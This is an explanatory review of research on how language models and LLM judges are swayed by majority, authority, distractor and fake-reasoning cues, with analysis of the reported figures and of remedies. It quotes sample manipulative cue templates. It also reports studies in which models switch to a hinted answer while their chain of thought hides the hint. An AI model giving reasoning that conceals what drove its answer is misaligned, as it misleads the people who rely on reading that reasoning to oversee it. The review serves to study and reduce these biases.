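Testing whether the type of question matters requires keeping the cue and format the same. *The Silent Judge* (2025) comes closer to this. It asked LLM judges to compare pairs of responses labelled as new (from 2025) or old (from 1950), then swapped the labels. GPT-4o's verdicts shifted towards the newer label by 30% on factual questions and 16% on creative writing. Gemini's shifted by 16% and 4%. Labels that attributed a response to a person or an unknown source seemed to affect verdicts more in creative writing. The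 effect of question type therefore depends on the label, and factual questions are not generally less prone to bias.

Models can also defer when they have the evidence to check an answer. In a single case from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges with access to a database each confirmed that a migration had moved all 200 rows. One of them had also read a false assessment from an "expert", and it marked the run as failed despite what it had just verified.

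### Is it a bias to mark down irrelevant text?

On preference pairs, the remark about hiking made models less likely to pick the response it named. Accuracy fell by 10 points when the remark named the better response and rose by 5 when it named the worse one. An equal penalty in both cases would produce roughly this difference, because the models picked the better response 72% of the time on clean prompts and so had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. They lost about 14% of their right answers and corrected about 18% of their wrong ones.

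Whether the penalty is an error depends on where the remark appears. Wang and colleagues' published examples put it directly after the question, before either response begins. The responses are unchanged, so a judge has no reason to penalise either one for the remark. If the remark were part of a response, such as a sentence about hiking in a response about a rock concert, it would make that response worse, and a good judge should mark it down. A rise in accuracy when the worse response contains the remark would then be a sign of good judgement.

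These results also differ from the earlier ones on CoBBLEr, where several models picked the response named in an irrelevant sentence much more often than chance. The remarks were similar, which suggests that a strange sentence about a response can make models either more or less likely to choose it. Wang and colleagues' example also goes against their average. Given the remark "Answer A will go hiking this weekend", DeepSeek-R1 wrongly chose answer A. Its chain of thought identified the remark as unrelated, then raised the possibility of a typing error in the prompt. Both answers correctly said that a pear had started in a red suitcase, so here too the difference between the better and the worse response was small.

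A test can separate these explanations by putting the same sentence inside the response in one version and outside it in another. If the sentence affects the judgement only when it is inside the response, the judge is assessing the quality of the response, whereas an equal effect in both versions means the judge is wrongly influenced by stray text.

On exam questions, the remark changed average accuracy by no more than 3 points in any subject. Distractors could still do harm on factual questions when they contain something a model can use in a calculation, like the additional lollipops in the Bangla problems, which a sentence about hiking does not.

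### Clean scores that don't match

A model's clean accuracy on a given dataset should be about the same in each of Wang and colleagues' tests. Often it wasn't.

| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy in the majority test | In the authority test | In the distractor test |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-70b, mathematics | 37% | 57% | 45% |
| R1-70b, history | 75% | 61% | 53% |
| GPT-4o, chemistry | 53% | 53% | 30% |
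| DeepSeek-V3, Emerton-DPO | 70% | 54% | 70% |

If the tests used the same 100 questions, two averages of three runs would typically differ by chance by no more than about 4 points. With a new draw of 100 questions each time, they would typically differ by about 7 points. A gap of 20 points therefore suggests that something else changed between the tests, such as the prompt or the way a program extracted the answers.

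The choice of clean score can reverse a result. With the authority cue, R1-70b scored 38% on mathematics, which is 19 points below its clean score in that test but 1 point above its clean score in the majority test.

Other figures also look wrong. Under the majority cue, R1-70b and DeepSeek-R1 each have identical figures for history and psychology, probably because someone copied two rows by mistake. Leaving out the two history rows changes the exam average only from -1.8 to -1.5. The text also gives DeepSeek-R1's loss from distraction on Emerton-DPO as 18 points, but the results table gives 12, and 18 is the average for all five models.

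Single cells in this study are therefore weak evidence. The majority's effect on preference pairs is more reliable because it appears in all 20 combinations and is usually large. The loss from the authority cue on exam questions is also more reliable. The small gain from authority on preference pairs could easily be noise.

### One small model on three benchmarks

In their 2026 study, Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, the medical questions in MedQA and the everyday scenes in HellaSwag before training it to resist bias. The MMLU-Pro test set had 432 questions on biology, computer science, economics and health, each cut down to two options.

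| Benchmark | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with a wrong majority cue | Answers changed | Accuracy with a wrong authority cue | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, two options | 77.0% | 70.1% | 36.4% | 73.1% | 31.5% |
| MedQA | 74.5% | 70.0% | 21.5% | 41.5% | 48.1% |
| HellaSwag | 80.0% | 69.0% | 25.0% | 26.5% | 67.3% |

The majority cue lowered accuracy by between 4.5 and 11 points on MMLU-Pro, MedQA and HellaSwag. The authority cue lowered it by 4 points on MMLU-Pro, 33 on MedQA and more than 53 on HellaSwag. Clean accuracy was similar on all three, so a general lack of knowledge can't explain why the authority cue's effect varied so much. The results also don't establish that a small model defers to experts on medicine and common sense but not on university subjects.

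Differences in wording are also an unlikely explanation. The researchers describe one collection of more than 30 authority templates, such as "Field experts recommend option X" and "A study indicates that option X is better", and don't mention separate ones for each benchmark.

The number of options is a more plausible explanation. The researchers describe all their evaluations as a choice between two options, but they also report a ten-option version of MMLU-Pro, and they don't state the number for MedQA or HellaSwag, which normally have four. On MMLU-Pro, the authority cue changed 31.5% of answers with two options and 62.5% with ten, while the majority cue changed 36.4% with two and 15.6% with ten. If MedQA and HellaSwag kept their usual four options, the number of options could account for much of the gap between them and two-option MMLU-Pro.

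It could also account for part of the 2025 pattern, in which the majority mattered most on pairs and authority mattered most on ten-option questions, though probably not all of it. Qwen3-4B lost only 7 points to the majority cue on two-option exam questions, whereas the five models in the earlier study lost an average of 25 on preference pairs. This comparison is weak, though, because it sets one small model against five larger ones.

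The position of the cues may also have mattered. The majority cue came after all the options, while the authority cue was attached to the text of the wrong option. A label such as "[Recommended by authoritative analysis]" may stand out more when nine other options lack it. Wang and colleagues list this difference among the limitations of their study. A better test would put both cues in both positions, with two, four and ten options.

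The MMLU-Pro figures also look implausible. With two options, accuracy and the share of changed answers determine how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. By this calculation, a wrong authority cue corrected about 14 mistakes per 100 questions, while a correct one corrected only about 9. A cue that supports the wrong answer shouldn't correct more mistakes than one that supports the right answer. Unreadable replies or mismatched runs are a more likely explanation than a real effect, and either would make the small loss of 4 points unreliable.

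The distractor results are less reliable. On MedQA, accuracy reportedly rose from 74.5% to 81.5% with a distractor, but only 3.8% of answers changed, which is too few to explain that rise. On MMLU-Pro, the model is reported to have the same accuracy (45.9%) and the same robustness rate (40.6%) on two different sets of questions. The figures for at least one set are probably a copying error.

Some questions also no longer had a single correct answer after the researchers reduced them to two options. One question is about where an observer would have to be for the clocks on a fast spaceship passing Earth to appear to run slow, and the options are "Earth" and "From the moon". The answer key says Earth, but the moon moves slowly relative to Earth, so the clocks would appear slow from there as well. Qwen3-4B chose the moon after reading that authoritative analysis recommended it. The benchmark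 counts this as an error caused by authority, although the answer is consistent with the physics.

### Choosing papers, products and job applicants

Companies increasingly use language models to choose among real options. These choices resemble both preference judgements and factual questions, because they have no answer key but some options meet the stated requirements better than others. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test from 200 choices in each of three settings.

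In academic review, the best paper had an average reviewer score above 7, while the others were borderline rejections with scores from 5 to 6. In online shopping, the best product met every requirement in the user's search and the others missed one. In recruitment, the best applicant had the right education, experience and skills, and the others had two of the three. The researchers then added a cue to one of the weaker options.

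The cue for a paper might be a claim that it is affiliated with Google DeepMind or has 12,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For a product, it might be a famous brand name or a claim of more than 10,000 sales in the past month. For an applicant, it might be a recommendation from a chief executive. The table shows how often each model picked the best option before and after the researchers added the cue.

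| Model | Paper: famous affiliation | Paper: popularity | Product: famous brand | Product: popularity | Applicant: CEO's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5 → 60.0 | 92.5 → 67.0 | 86.5 → 76.5 | 86.5 → 62.5 | 64.5 → 44.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0 → 57.0 | 90.0 → 78.0 | 93.5 → 84.5 | 84.0 → 55.5 | 83.5 → 41.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 → 84.0 | 94.0 → 86.0 | 86.0 → 77.5 | 86.0 → 66.5 | 82.0 → 73.5 |
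| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.0 → 68.0 | 85.0 → 69.0 | 89.5 → 84.0 | 89.5 → 71.0 | 80.0 → 74.5 |
| Average drop | 24 | 15 | 8 | 23 | 19 |

Authority had more influence than popularity on the choice of papers, but less on the choice of products. Other results also cast doubt on whether either cue is stronger in general. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tested LLM judges on nine question sets, including GSM8K and MMLU. The average downward shift in scores was 1.56 for majority cues and 0.79 for authority cues, and majority cues had the larger effect on eight of the nine sets. Wang and colleagues (2025) found the reverse on exam questions, where authority cues had a large effect and majority cues had little.

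Tang and colleagues assume that the cues leave the quality of an option unchanged. The cues don't change the underlying paper or product, but a reader who believes that 12,000 people have starred a paper's code has learned something about how useful it is. A recommendation from a former employer is ordinary evidence in recruitment. The case for calling the cue's effect a bias is strongest in shopping, where the popular product misses a requirement that the user stated, however many people have bought it. For papers and job candidates, the main objection to following the cue is that nobody has verified it.

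Another weakness is that the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet add the authority cues for products and applicants by rewriting the descriptions, and a rewrite can make an option more attractive in ways unrelated to the brand or the recommendation. The popularity claims were fixed phrases, so they don't have this problem. The clean scores also varied between tests, as in Wang and colleagues' study. Gemini 3 Pro picked the best applicant in 56.5% to 91.0% of clean trials, depending on the test, which makes its 42-point drop hard to interpret.

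Irrelevant remarks, such as a promise to save polar bears, had little average effect on the choice of papers or products. In recruitment, they lowered accuracy by 9 to 29 points. In a separate recruitment run, GPT-4o picked the applicant with the remark in 28% of cases, up from 13%. A reader might also count concern for polar bears in an applicant's favour, so the remark is a poor example of a meaningless distractor.

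In the same series of runs, Tang and colleagues made the other applicants weaker, so that they met one criterion instead of two. GPT-4o's clean accuracy rose from 85% to about 98%, and the cues no longer had an effect. The authority cue had lowered accuracy by 11.5 points when the applicants were close, but accuracy with the cue was now 99%. A test with clearly unequal options can therefore miss an effect that would matter on a real shortlist, where candidates are often close. A large effect among close candidates also doesn't mean that a famous name will get a clearly unqualified applicant chosen.

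## Effects of model size and of step-by-step reasoning

Many of the models tested so far are small, and developers have already replaced most of the larger ones. How well the results apply to newer models depends partly on whether larger models, and models trained to reason before answering, are harder to influence. Both may be, because a larger model can answer more questions correctly without help, and a model that works through a problem produces evidence it can weigh against the opinion of a majority or an expert.

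### One model family at four sizes

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In a 2026 study, Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of four sizes, before any training to resist bias, on the same 432 two-option questions from MMLU-Pro.

| Parameters | Clean accuracy | With a wrong majority cue | Accuracy drop | With a wrong authority cue | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
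| 1.7 billion | 84.3% | 68.3% | 16.0 points | 70.4% | 13.9 points |
| 4 billion | 77.0% | 70.1% | 6.9 | 73.1% | 3.9 |
| 8 billion | 79.6% | 72.5% | 7.1 | 73.8% | 5.8 |
| 14 billion | – | 75.2% | – | – | – |

With the wrong majority cue, accuracy rose with each increase in model size. The drop in accuracy caused by the cue more than halved between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then stayed about the same at 8 billion. With the cue, the smallest model was almost as accurate as the 4-billion one, but its accuracy had dropped much more. How much the cue lowered the largest model's accuracy can't be determined from its 75.2% score alone.

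Even the steady rise with model size is uncertain. Neighbouring sizes differ by only 1.8 to 2.7 points, which could easily be chance with 432 questions, although the 7-point gap between the smallest and largest models probably isn't.

The clean scores are a bigger problem, because the smallest model has the highest one, 84.3%. On the study's other set of 246 questions, the two smaller models scored about the same on clean prompts (68.2% and 66.2%), and a wrong majority cue lowered their accuracy by only 6.4 and 2.9 points. The 84.3% also doesn't fit the smallest model's robustness rate of 58%, which means that 42% of its answers changed. With two options, that many changes can produce a 16-point drop in accuracy only if 29% of answers go from right to wrong and 13% from wrong to right. But the model got only 15.7% of clean prompts wrong, so it would have corrected more than four fifths of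 its mistakes after seeing a majority endorse them. Mismatched runs or unreadable replies are more likely explanations, and either would make the 16-point drop unreliable.

Option order affected these models more than the majority opinion did. Qwen3-4B got 93.2% right when the correct answer came first and 47.7% when it came second, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model got 79.5% and 59.1%. On the other set of questions, the smaller model had the larger gap, so model size had no consistent effect on the gap.

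A model's family can matter more than its size. Llama-3.2-3B is between the two smallest Qwen3 models in size, yet a wrong majority cue cut its accuracy from 60.6% to 25.4%. Soffer and colleagues likewise found that it conformed far more than any other model they tested. In the 2026 study, however, its accuracy also fell to 24.2% when the added text was just an irrelevant personal remark, so much of the loss may be unrelated to majority opinion.

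Soffer and colleagues found a clear trend across three model families, with models of up to 4 billion parameters conforming about four times as often as those with at least 27 billion. Size is a less reliable predictor of bias when models judge code, where misleading comments affected GPT-4o more than GPT-4o-mini.

A larger model may have a lower flip rate only because fewer of its correct answers are low-confidence, even if it responds to the cue in the same way as a smaller one. Suppose a cue makes two models each change 5% of their high-confidence correct answers and 50% of their low-confidence ones. If 60% of the smaller model's correct answers are low-confidence, its flip rate is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 50%, or 32%. If only 10% of the larger model's correct answers are low-confidence, its flip rate is 9.5%. Researchers can test whether size also changes how a model responds to a cue by sampling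 each clean prompt many times and comparing models only on questions that each of them answers correctly every time.

### Forty-five models and eight other biases

The largest comparison of model sizes does not cover bandwagon, authority or distraction effects. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight other biases from the psychological literature, including anchoring, framing and confirmation bias (preferring evidence that fits an existing belief). They wrote 220 scenarios with psychologists, filled in each one in 25 different ways, and wrote every version at five levels of detail. They also ran 20 of the models at several temperatures, which brought the total to about 2.8 million responses.

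The share of answers consistent with a bias ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The seven Qwen2.5 models allow a comparison within one family. The table gives the percentage of these answers averaged across all eight biases and for three of them separately.

| Parameters | Average of eight biases | Confirmation | Framing | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 57.3% | 59.7% | 70.4% | 57.2% |
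| 1.5 billion | 54.4% | 13.9% | 86.8% | 52.8% |
| 3 billion | 40.5% | 4.7% | 65.2% | 50.0% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 4.9% | 64.2% | 53.0% |
| 14 billion | 33.7% | 0.5% | 63.5% | 60.9% |
| 32 billion | 30.6% | 7.8% | 39.8% | 59.9% |
| 72 billion | 30.6% | 8.6% | 44.2% | 59.5% |

The average of the three biases fell as model size increased to 32 billion parameters and then stopped falling, but each bias changed differently. Confirmation bias had almost disappeared at 3 billion parameters, while framing bias fell most between 14 and 32 billion. Representativeness bias fell to 50% at 3 billion, then rose to about 60% from 14 billion onwards. Across all the models, size accounted for 20% of the variation in the tendency to read a good or bad meaning into an ambiguous event, 12% for framing, 2% for anchoring and less than 1% for representativeness.

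Representativeness bias means judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype, as in the Linda problem. In one scenario, Gemma 2 9B had to say whether the casually dressed Benjamin or the formally dressed James was more likely to be a photographer. It chose Benjamin, and Knipper and colleagues count this as biased because the model should have said it could be either. But if photographers dress casually more often than other people do, Benjamin is the better guess. Larger models may fail to improve on such items partly because the "biased" answer is defensible.

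Knipper and colleagues' main claim about size is hard to interpret. They write in their abstract that models with more than 32 billion parameters can reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases", but in their conclusion they write "up to 39.5%". The worst and best averages, 57.3% and 17.8%, differ by 39.5 points, so the figure probably describes that gap and not a share of cases. The gap can't show what happens above 32 billion parameters, because OpenAI hasn't published the size of o4-mini. Knipper and colleagues also report that 56% of the improvement occurs between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and that gains diminish after that. The remaining 44% would have to come from larger models, which doesn't look like diminishing gains.

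The scoring may also favour some models. A program identified the chosen answer by searching the response for text resembling each option and for positive or negative words nearby. It probably misreads long responses that discuss every option more often than short ones. Answers unrelated to any option counted as unbiased, so a model could improve its score by failing to answer.

More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases. The share of answers showing availability bias fell by 14.9 points between the least detailed prompts and the best of the longer ones. Availability bias means judging an event more likely because an example comes easily to mind. Overattribution, or blaming a person's character for behaviour that circumstances might explain, became more common. Knipper and colleagues give the increase as up to 8.8%, but their table shows 14.4 points between the first and third levels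 of detail. The extra detail may have drawn the models' attention to the person in the scenario, such as an irritable job applicant.

Some of the longer prompts also asked for an objective, accurate or fair answer, and the longest added true background information. The improvement may therefore have come from the instruction to be objective rather than the added detail, so merely lengthening a prompt may not produce the same result.

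The models in both size comparisons date from 2025 or earlier. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested six newer models, but their sentences had no answer key, and the companies don't publish the models' sizes. On Kumar and Chopra's trivia questions, which had correct answers, Grok-4.20 usually followed the "verified source" and Gemini-3.1-Pro hardly ever did, so newer models aren't necessarily resistant to authority cues.

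### Reasoning models and their siblings

Soffer and colleagues halved average conformity by telling ordinary models to reason first. Reasoning models need a separate comparison because they have also had further training. Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two pairs of related models. One pair is DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which come from the same series. The other is Llama 3.3 and R1-70b, a version of Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek trained to reason. The table gives average accuracy on the four sets of preference pairs when a majority cue favoured the worse response.

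| Model | Reasoning model | Clean accuracy | With the cue | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 70.3% | 49.8% | 20.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 71.3% | 38.8% | 32.5 |
| R1-70b | Yes | 67.5% | 39.8% | 27.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 73.8% | 37.3% | 36.5 |

Both reasoning models lost less accuracy than their non-reasoning counterparts, including in seven of the eight comparisons on individual datasets. Yet Wang and colleagues write that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to majority claims. They cite R1's fall from 73% to 37% on Emerton-DPO, but V3 fell further on that dataset, from 70% to 25%.

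Averaging by type of model would hide the difference between sibling models. Ordinary models lost 25 points on average and reasoning models lost 24, but the average for ordinary models includes the fifth model, GPT-4o, which lost only 7. GPT-4o differs from the DeepSeek and Llama models in many ways besides reasoning, so the sibling pairs are better evidence.

The comparison between R1 and V3 is more convincing than the one between R1-70b and Llama 3.3. R1 and V3 were about equally accurate on clean prompts, and R1 was 11 points more accurate when the cue was present. R1-70b was less accurate than Llama 3.3 on clean prompts and only 2.5 points more accurate with the cue. Most of the difference between their accuracy drops comes from R1-70b's lower starting accuracy. On Py-DPO, for example, R1-70b fell from 65% to 53% and Llama 3.3 from 85% to 55%.

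On exam questions, the majority cue had little effect on any of the four models, but the authority cue had a large one. Averaged over the four subjects, R1 lost 11 points and V3 lost 22, while R1-70b lost 20 and Llama 3.3 lost 14. Reasoning therefore went with a smaller loss in the first pair and a larger loss in the second.

| Model | Average drop in mathematics and chemistry | Average drop in history and psychology |
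|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 points | 14.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 | 15 |
| R1-70b | 10.5 | 29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 11.5 |

Both reasoning models lost less than their non-reasoning counterparts in mathematics and chemistry, where a model can often calculate the answer. In history and psychology, R1 did no better than V3, and R1-70b did much worse than Llama 3.3. A chain of thought can't derive a historical fact that the model can't recall, and it may make the model more likely to adopt the expert's view. This is only a hypothesis, because Wang and colleagues didn't design the study to compare these groups of subjects, and R1-70b's clean scores varied a lot from one test to another.

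Knipper and colleagues found a similar pattern. Whether a model was a reasoning model accounted for 21.5% of the variation in framing bias but less than 4% of the variation in any other bias, and it made no detectable difference for four of the eight biases. Framing is the bias that a calculation can most easily remove. One example compares a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate to one with an 83% success rate, and subtracting 11 from 100 shows that the first surgeon is better. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter reasoning version of Llama gave biased answers to 29.5% of the framing items, compared with 58.5% for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B. The two models had almost equal rates of biased answers on the anchoring items.

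Training a model to reason can also change its knowledge and its tendency to agree, so a reasoning model and its non-reasoning sibling can differ in more than whether they reason. Comparing the same model with reasoning switched on and off avoids this problem.

### The same judge with and without reasoning

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran small Qwen3 models as judges with "thinking mode" on or off. The judges compared pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark with categories for chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. To measure accuracy, the researchers showed each pair in both orders, so that a preference for the first response couldn't help or harm a judge overall.

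Thinking raised the accuracy of the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, from 60.1% to 78.8% on the difficult chat pairs and from 77.1% to 96.1% on the reasoning pairs. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved from 51.5% to 70.3% on the reasoning pairs but stayed below 50% on difficult chat and safety. A model apparently needs a certain amount of ability before written reasoning can improve its judgement.

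Using a sample of 1,000, the researchers then measured how often the 4-billion model kept its verdict when they changed the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Verdicts kept without thinking | Verdicts kept with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that 90% of people believe one response is better | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| An irrelevant remark about one assistant's volunteer work | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| A label such as "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert" | 91.2% | 93.2% |
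| The two responses swapped | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| The worse response made longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

In Jayarao and colleagues' study, thinking made the judges' verdicts more stable, by 5.2 points with the majority claim and 4.6 points with the irrelevant remark. The majority claim changed more verdicts than the remark did, by 2.6 points without thinking and 2.0 points with it. Jayarao and colleagues conclude that thinking makes judges more robust to bias, but most of the benefit looks like a general gain in stability, with little extra resistance to majorities. Running the unchanged prompt twice in each mode would show how much of the gain remains when there is no cue.

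The exceptions included the labels, where the thinking judge kept slightly fewer verdicts than the non-thinking one on both the ordinary chat pairs (96.9% compared with 97.7%) and the difficult ones (83.7% compared with 85.7%). One label, "Human Expert", is an authority cue, but the results combine it with the names of two AI systems, so they don't show whether thinking helped against authority.

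A company that uses an LLM judge benefits from stable verdicts, whatever makes them stable. Thinking required about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation for the 4-billion-parameter model and improved its accuracy. However, Gema and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 became less accurate on simple questions with distractors as its reasoning grew longer.

### Text that imitates reasoning

Training a model to write and rely on long chains of thought could make it trust anything that looks like one. *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding text that resembled reasoning to questions given to 17 models. The questions came from the same four preference datasets and four exam subjects as in the sibling comparison, but every question had two options.

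In one set of tests, a short phrase such as "wait wait" or "Let me think" came between the correct option and the wrong one. In the other, an argument for the wrong answer followed both options. Depending on the version, the argument was a one-line justification, a longer series of steps, or a passage in which the writer claimed to have preferred the right answer at first and then reconsidered.

The short phrases lowered accuracy by up to 10 to 15% on the most vulnerable preference data and by about 2 to 9% on exam questions. OpenAI's o1 remained accurate on exam questions, but its accuracy on preference pairs fell from 79% to 65%. Ordinary models had robustness rates about 10 points higher than those of reasoning models on both kinds of question. With the planted arguments, reasoning models were more robust on exam questions, while ordinary models were more robust on preference pairs.

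These results seem to conflict with the sibling comparison, in which reasoning models lost less accuracy on preference pairs than their ordinary counterparts. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model treats a planted argument as part of its own reasoning. A claim about what 90% of people prefer doesn't resemble a step in an argument, which could explain the difference. But the studies used different models and measures. A robustness rate counts every change, and reasoning models may have been less stable at the temperature of 0.7 even without added text.

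The tests with short phrases have another weakness, because the wrong option always came second. With only two options, any loss of accuracy means that the model chose the second one more often. The results therefore can't distinguish between a phrase that made the second option look like a considered conclusion and one that merely disrupted the answer. Repeating the test with the correct option second would separate these explanations, since accuracy should rise if the phrase favours whatever follows it. A neutral phrase of the same length, such as "Here is the other option", would also be a useful control.

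Wang and colleagues had suggested the same mechanism in their 2025 study of sibling models, after finding that reasoning models often favoured the last option. They reasoned that training examples usually end with the conclusion, so a model learns to trust what comes last. But DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, preferred the second of two responses much more strongly than its reasoning sibling, R1. V3 was right on 55% of preference pairs when the better response came first and 89% when it came second, compared with 70% and 81% for R1. Learning to reason therefore can't be the main cause of this preference, although they suggest that the two models may share training data that produced it.

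Of the planted arguments, the short justification did the most harm, more than several lines of argument or pretended reflection. On preference pairs, reasoning models kept about 40% of their answers after the short justification and about 60% after the pretended reflection. The published example of a short justification is "Most experts agree B is correct, as it is commonly cited." It contains no reasoning about the question, only an authority cue and a majority claim. If the other short justifications were similar, part of the effect this study attributed to fake reasoning was ordinary authority and bandwagon bias.

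Accuracy and robustness both rose steadily in the Qwen2.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, whereas DeepSeek's reasoning models gained little robustness between 7 and 70 billion. At 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek's reasoning model was about as accurate as Qwen2.5 when the prompt contained fake reasoning, but its robustness rate was nearly 15 points lower.

### Whether the written reasoning mentions the cue

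A model's written reasoning may not show when a cue has influenced its answer. Turpin and colleagues gave early evidence of this in 2023. When the correct option in every worked example was (A), models tended to choose (A) for the next question too, and gave plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern. The models they tested, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, wrote a chain of thought when prompted but were not reasoning models.

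In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to exam questions, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, and looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. In most cases, then, someone reading only the chain of thought wouldn't have known that the hint played a part.

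In other tests, models mentioned the cue explicitly in their reasoning. The 2026 study by Wang and colleagues includes several chains of thought from Qwen3 models. In one, the model had to judge whether two statements about vector spaces were true, and a note on the wrong option said that field experts recommended it. The model correctly wrote that any linearly independent set can be extended to a basis, which makes the first statement true. It then wrote "Field experts would know better than me" and chose the recommended option, that both statements were false. On a question about property law, the model stated the relevant rule, but then wrote that studies in legal matters are usually reliable and chose the wrong answer that an unnamed "study" supported.

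Wang and colleagues conclude that cues override correct reasoning rather than prevent it. The vector-space example fits this well, but in two of their other examples the model didn't follow the majority. It was told that 62 people believed B was the answer to a chemistry problem and that 71 believed B was the answer to a divisibility problem. B was correct in both cases. Each time, the model began a sound calculation, paused at the number of people, and then chose A. The majority may have distracted the model or made it suspicious.

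The published examples were also selected, so they can't be used to estimate how often a model mentions a cue. Wang and colleagues say they randomly chose 50 chains of thought per method and counted some features in them. They report that the ordinary model acknowledged a conflicting cue and gave reasons for rejecting it in 8% of the chains, and checked its answer in 45%. But 45% of 50 is 22.5, so at least some of these percentages must come from a different number of examples.

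Models can also write that they are ignoring popular opinion without showing any work of their own. A version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained on examples of unbiased reasoning was asked for the smallest perfect square with three different prime factors. The options were 900 and 100, and the prompt included a claim that 61 people believed the answer was 900. The model wrote that it shouldn't let popular opinion influence its judgement, factored neither number, and chose 100. The majority was right, since 900 is 2² × 3² × 5² and 100 has only two different prime factors.

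Asking a model afterwards is no more dependable, since Qwen2 72B hardly ever acknowledged the group's influence in Weng and colleagues' tests.

A mention of the cue is also weak evidence that the cue changed the answer, because a model may mention a cue to reject it. Suppose a model switches to the cued answer on 40 of 200 questions, and its chain of thought mentions the cue on 24 of those 40 and on 96 of the other 160. The rate is 60% in both groups, so a mention doesn't help to identify the answers that changed. Researchers should therefore count mentions in both groups, and still rely on the comparison with clean prompts to determine whether the cue had an effect.

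## Reducing the effects and checking the remedy

Reading a model's chain of thought isn't a reliable safeguard, so the model has to become harder to influence. Changing the prompt is the easiest way to try this. Having a second model check each answer takes extra computation for every question, and retraining requires computing power and access to the model's parameters.

### Warnings, worked examples and self-reflection

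Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three additions to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before the user's message. The first was a warning about specific biases. For majority opinions, the warning read "Make up your own mind first before looking at what others think", and for authority, the model was told to check the facts itself. The second was five worked examples per bias, each with a question, a cue, the correct answer and an explanation of why the cue was irrelevant. The third, self-reflection, was a general instruction to check its reasoning for bias and adjust it if necessary.

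The researchers tested these remedies on the Truthy-DPO pairs and the chemistry questions. The majority and authority cues always pointed to a wrong answer. The table gives average accuracy across the five models. The clean scores come from the same study's tests without a cue or a remedy.

| Questions and cue | Clean | Wrong cue | With warning | With worked examples | With self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
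| Truthy-DPO, majority | 64% | 47% | 66% | 74% | 57% |
| Truthy-DPO, authority | 65% | 64% | 66% | 78% | 65% |
| Chemistry, majority | 50% | 50% | 48% | 54% | 58% |
| Chemistry, authority | 55% | 39% | 53% | 51% | 55% |

These changes are relative to the score with the wrong cue and no remedy. Against majority claims, the warning raised the Truthy-DPO score by 19 points, the examples by 27 and self-reflection by 10. On chemistry, the warning lowered the score by 2 points, while the examples raised it by 4 and self-reflection by 8. Against authority cues, the warning, the examples and self-reflection raised the score by 2, 14 and 1 points respectively on Truthy-DPO, and by 14, 12 and 16 on chemistry.

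Wang and colleagues conclude that examples work best for preference tasks and self-reflection for factual ones. But in two of the four rows, the cue had done almost no harm. The majority cue hadn't lowered average accuracy on chemistry, and the authority cue had lowered it by only 1 point on Truthy-DPO. When a cue lowers accuracy by 1 point and a remedy raises it by 14, most of the gain must come from something other than resistance to the cue.

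The worked examples may have improved the models' judgement generally, or they may have taught the models to reject whatever answer the cue supports. In the published examples for majority and authority cues, the crowd or the professor backs a wrong answer. On two-option questions, a model that always picked the other option would score 100% if every cue were wrong. Testing the models with the same worked examples on clean prompts and on prompts with correct cues would distinguish these explanations, because a habit of rejecting cues would lower accuracy when the cue is correct.

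The 4-point gain from examples on chemistry comes entirely from Llama 3.3, which rose from 43% to 81%, more than twice its clean score of 35%. Five examples can't teach a model that much chemistry, and ruling out one wrong option out of ten wouldn't raise its score much either. The other four models lost an average of 5 points.

Chemistry with an authority cue is a better test because the cue lowered scores substantially there. R1-70b distorts the average, since it lost only 2 points to the cue and then gained 20 from the warning and 22 from self-reflection. The cue lowered the other models' scores by about 20 points on average, of which the warning recovered 12, self-reflection 14 and the examples 17. These results are encouraging for remedies that take so little effort, although they come from one set of 100 questions.

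Wang and colleagues also say that self-reflection is particularly effective for reasoning models, but in three of the four rows, the average gain for these models was within a point of the gain for ordinary ones.

A remedy can also reduce bias without raising accuracy. On Truthy-DPO, Llama 3.3 got 45% right when an irrelevant remark named the better response and 73% when it named the worse one. With worked examples, the scores were 59% and 58%. The remark no longer seemed to affect accuracy, but the average score was almost unchanged.

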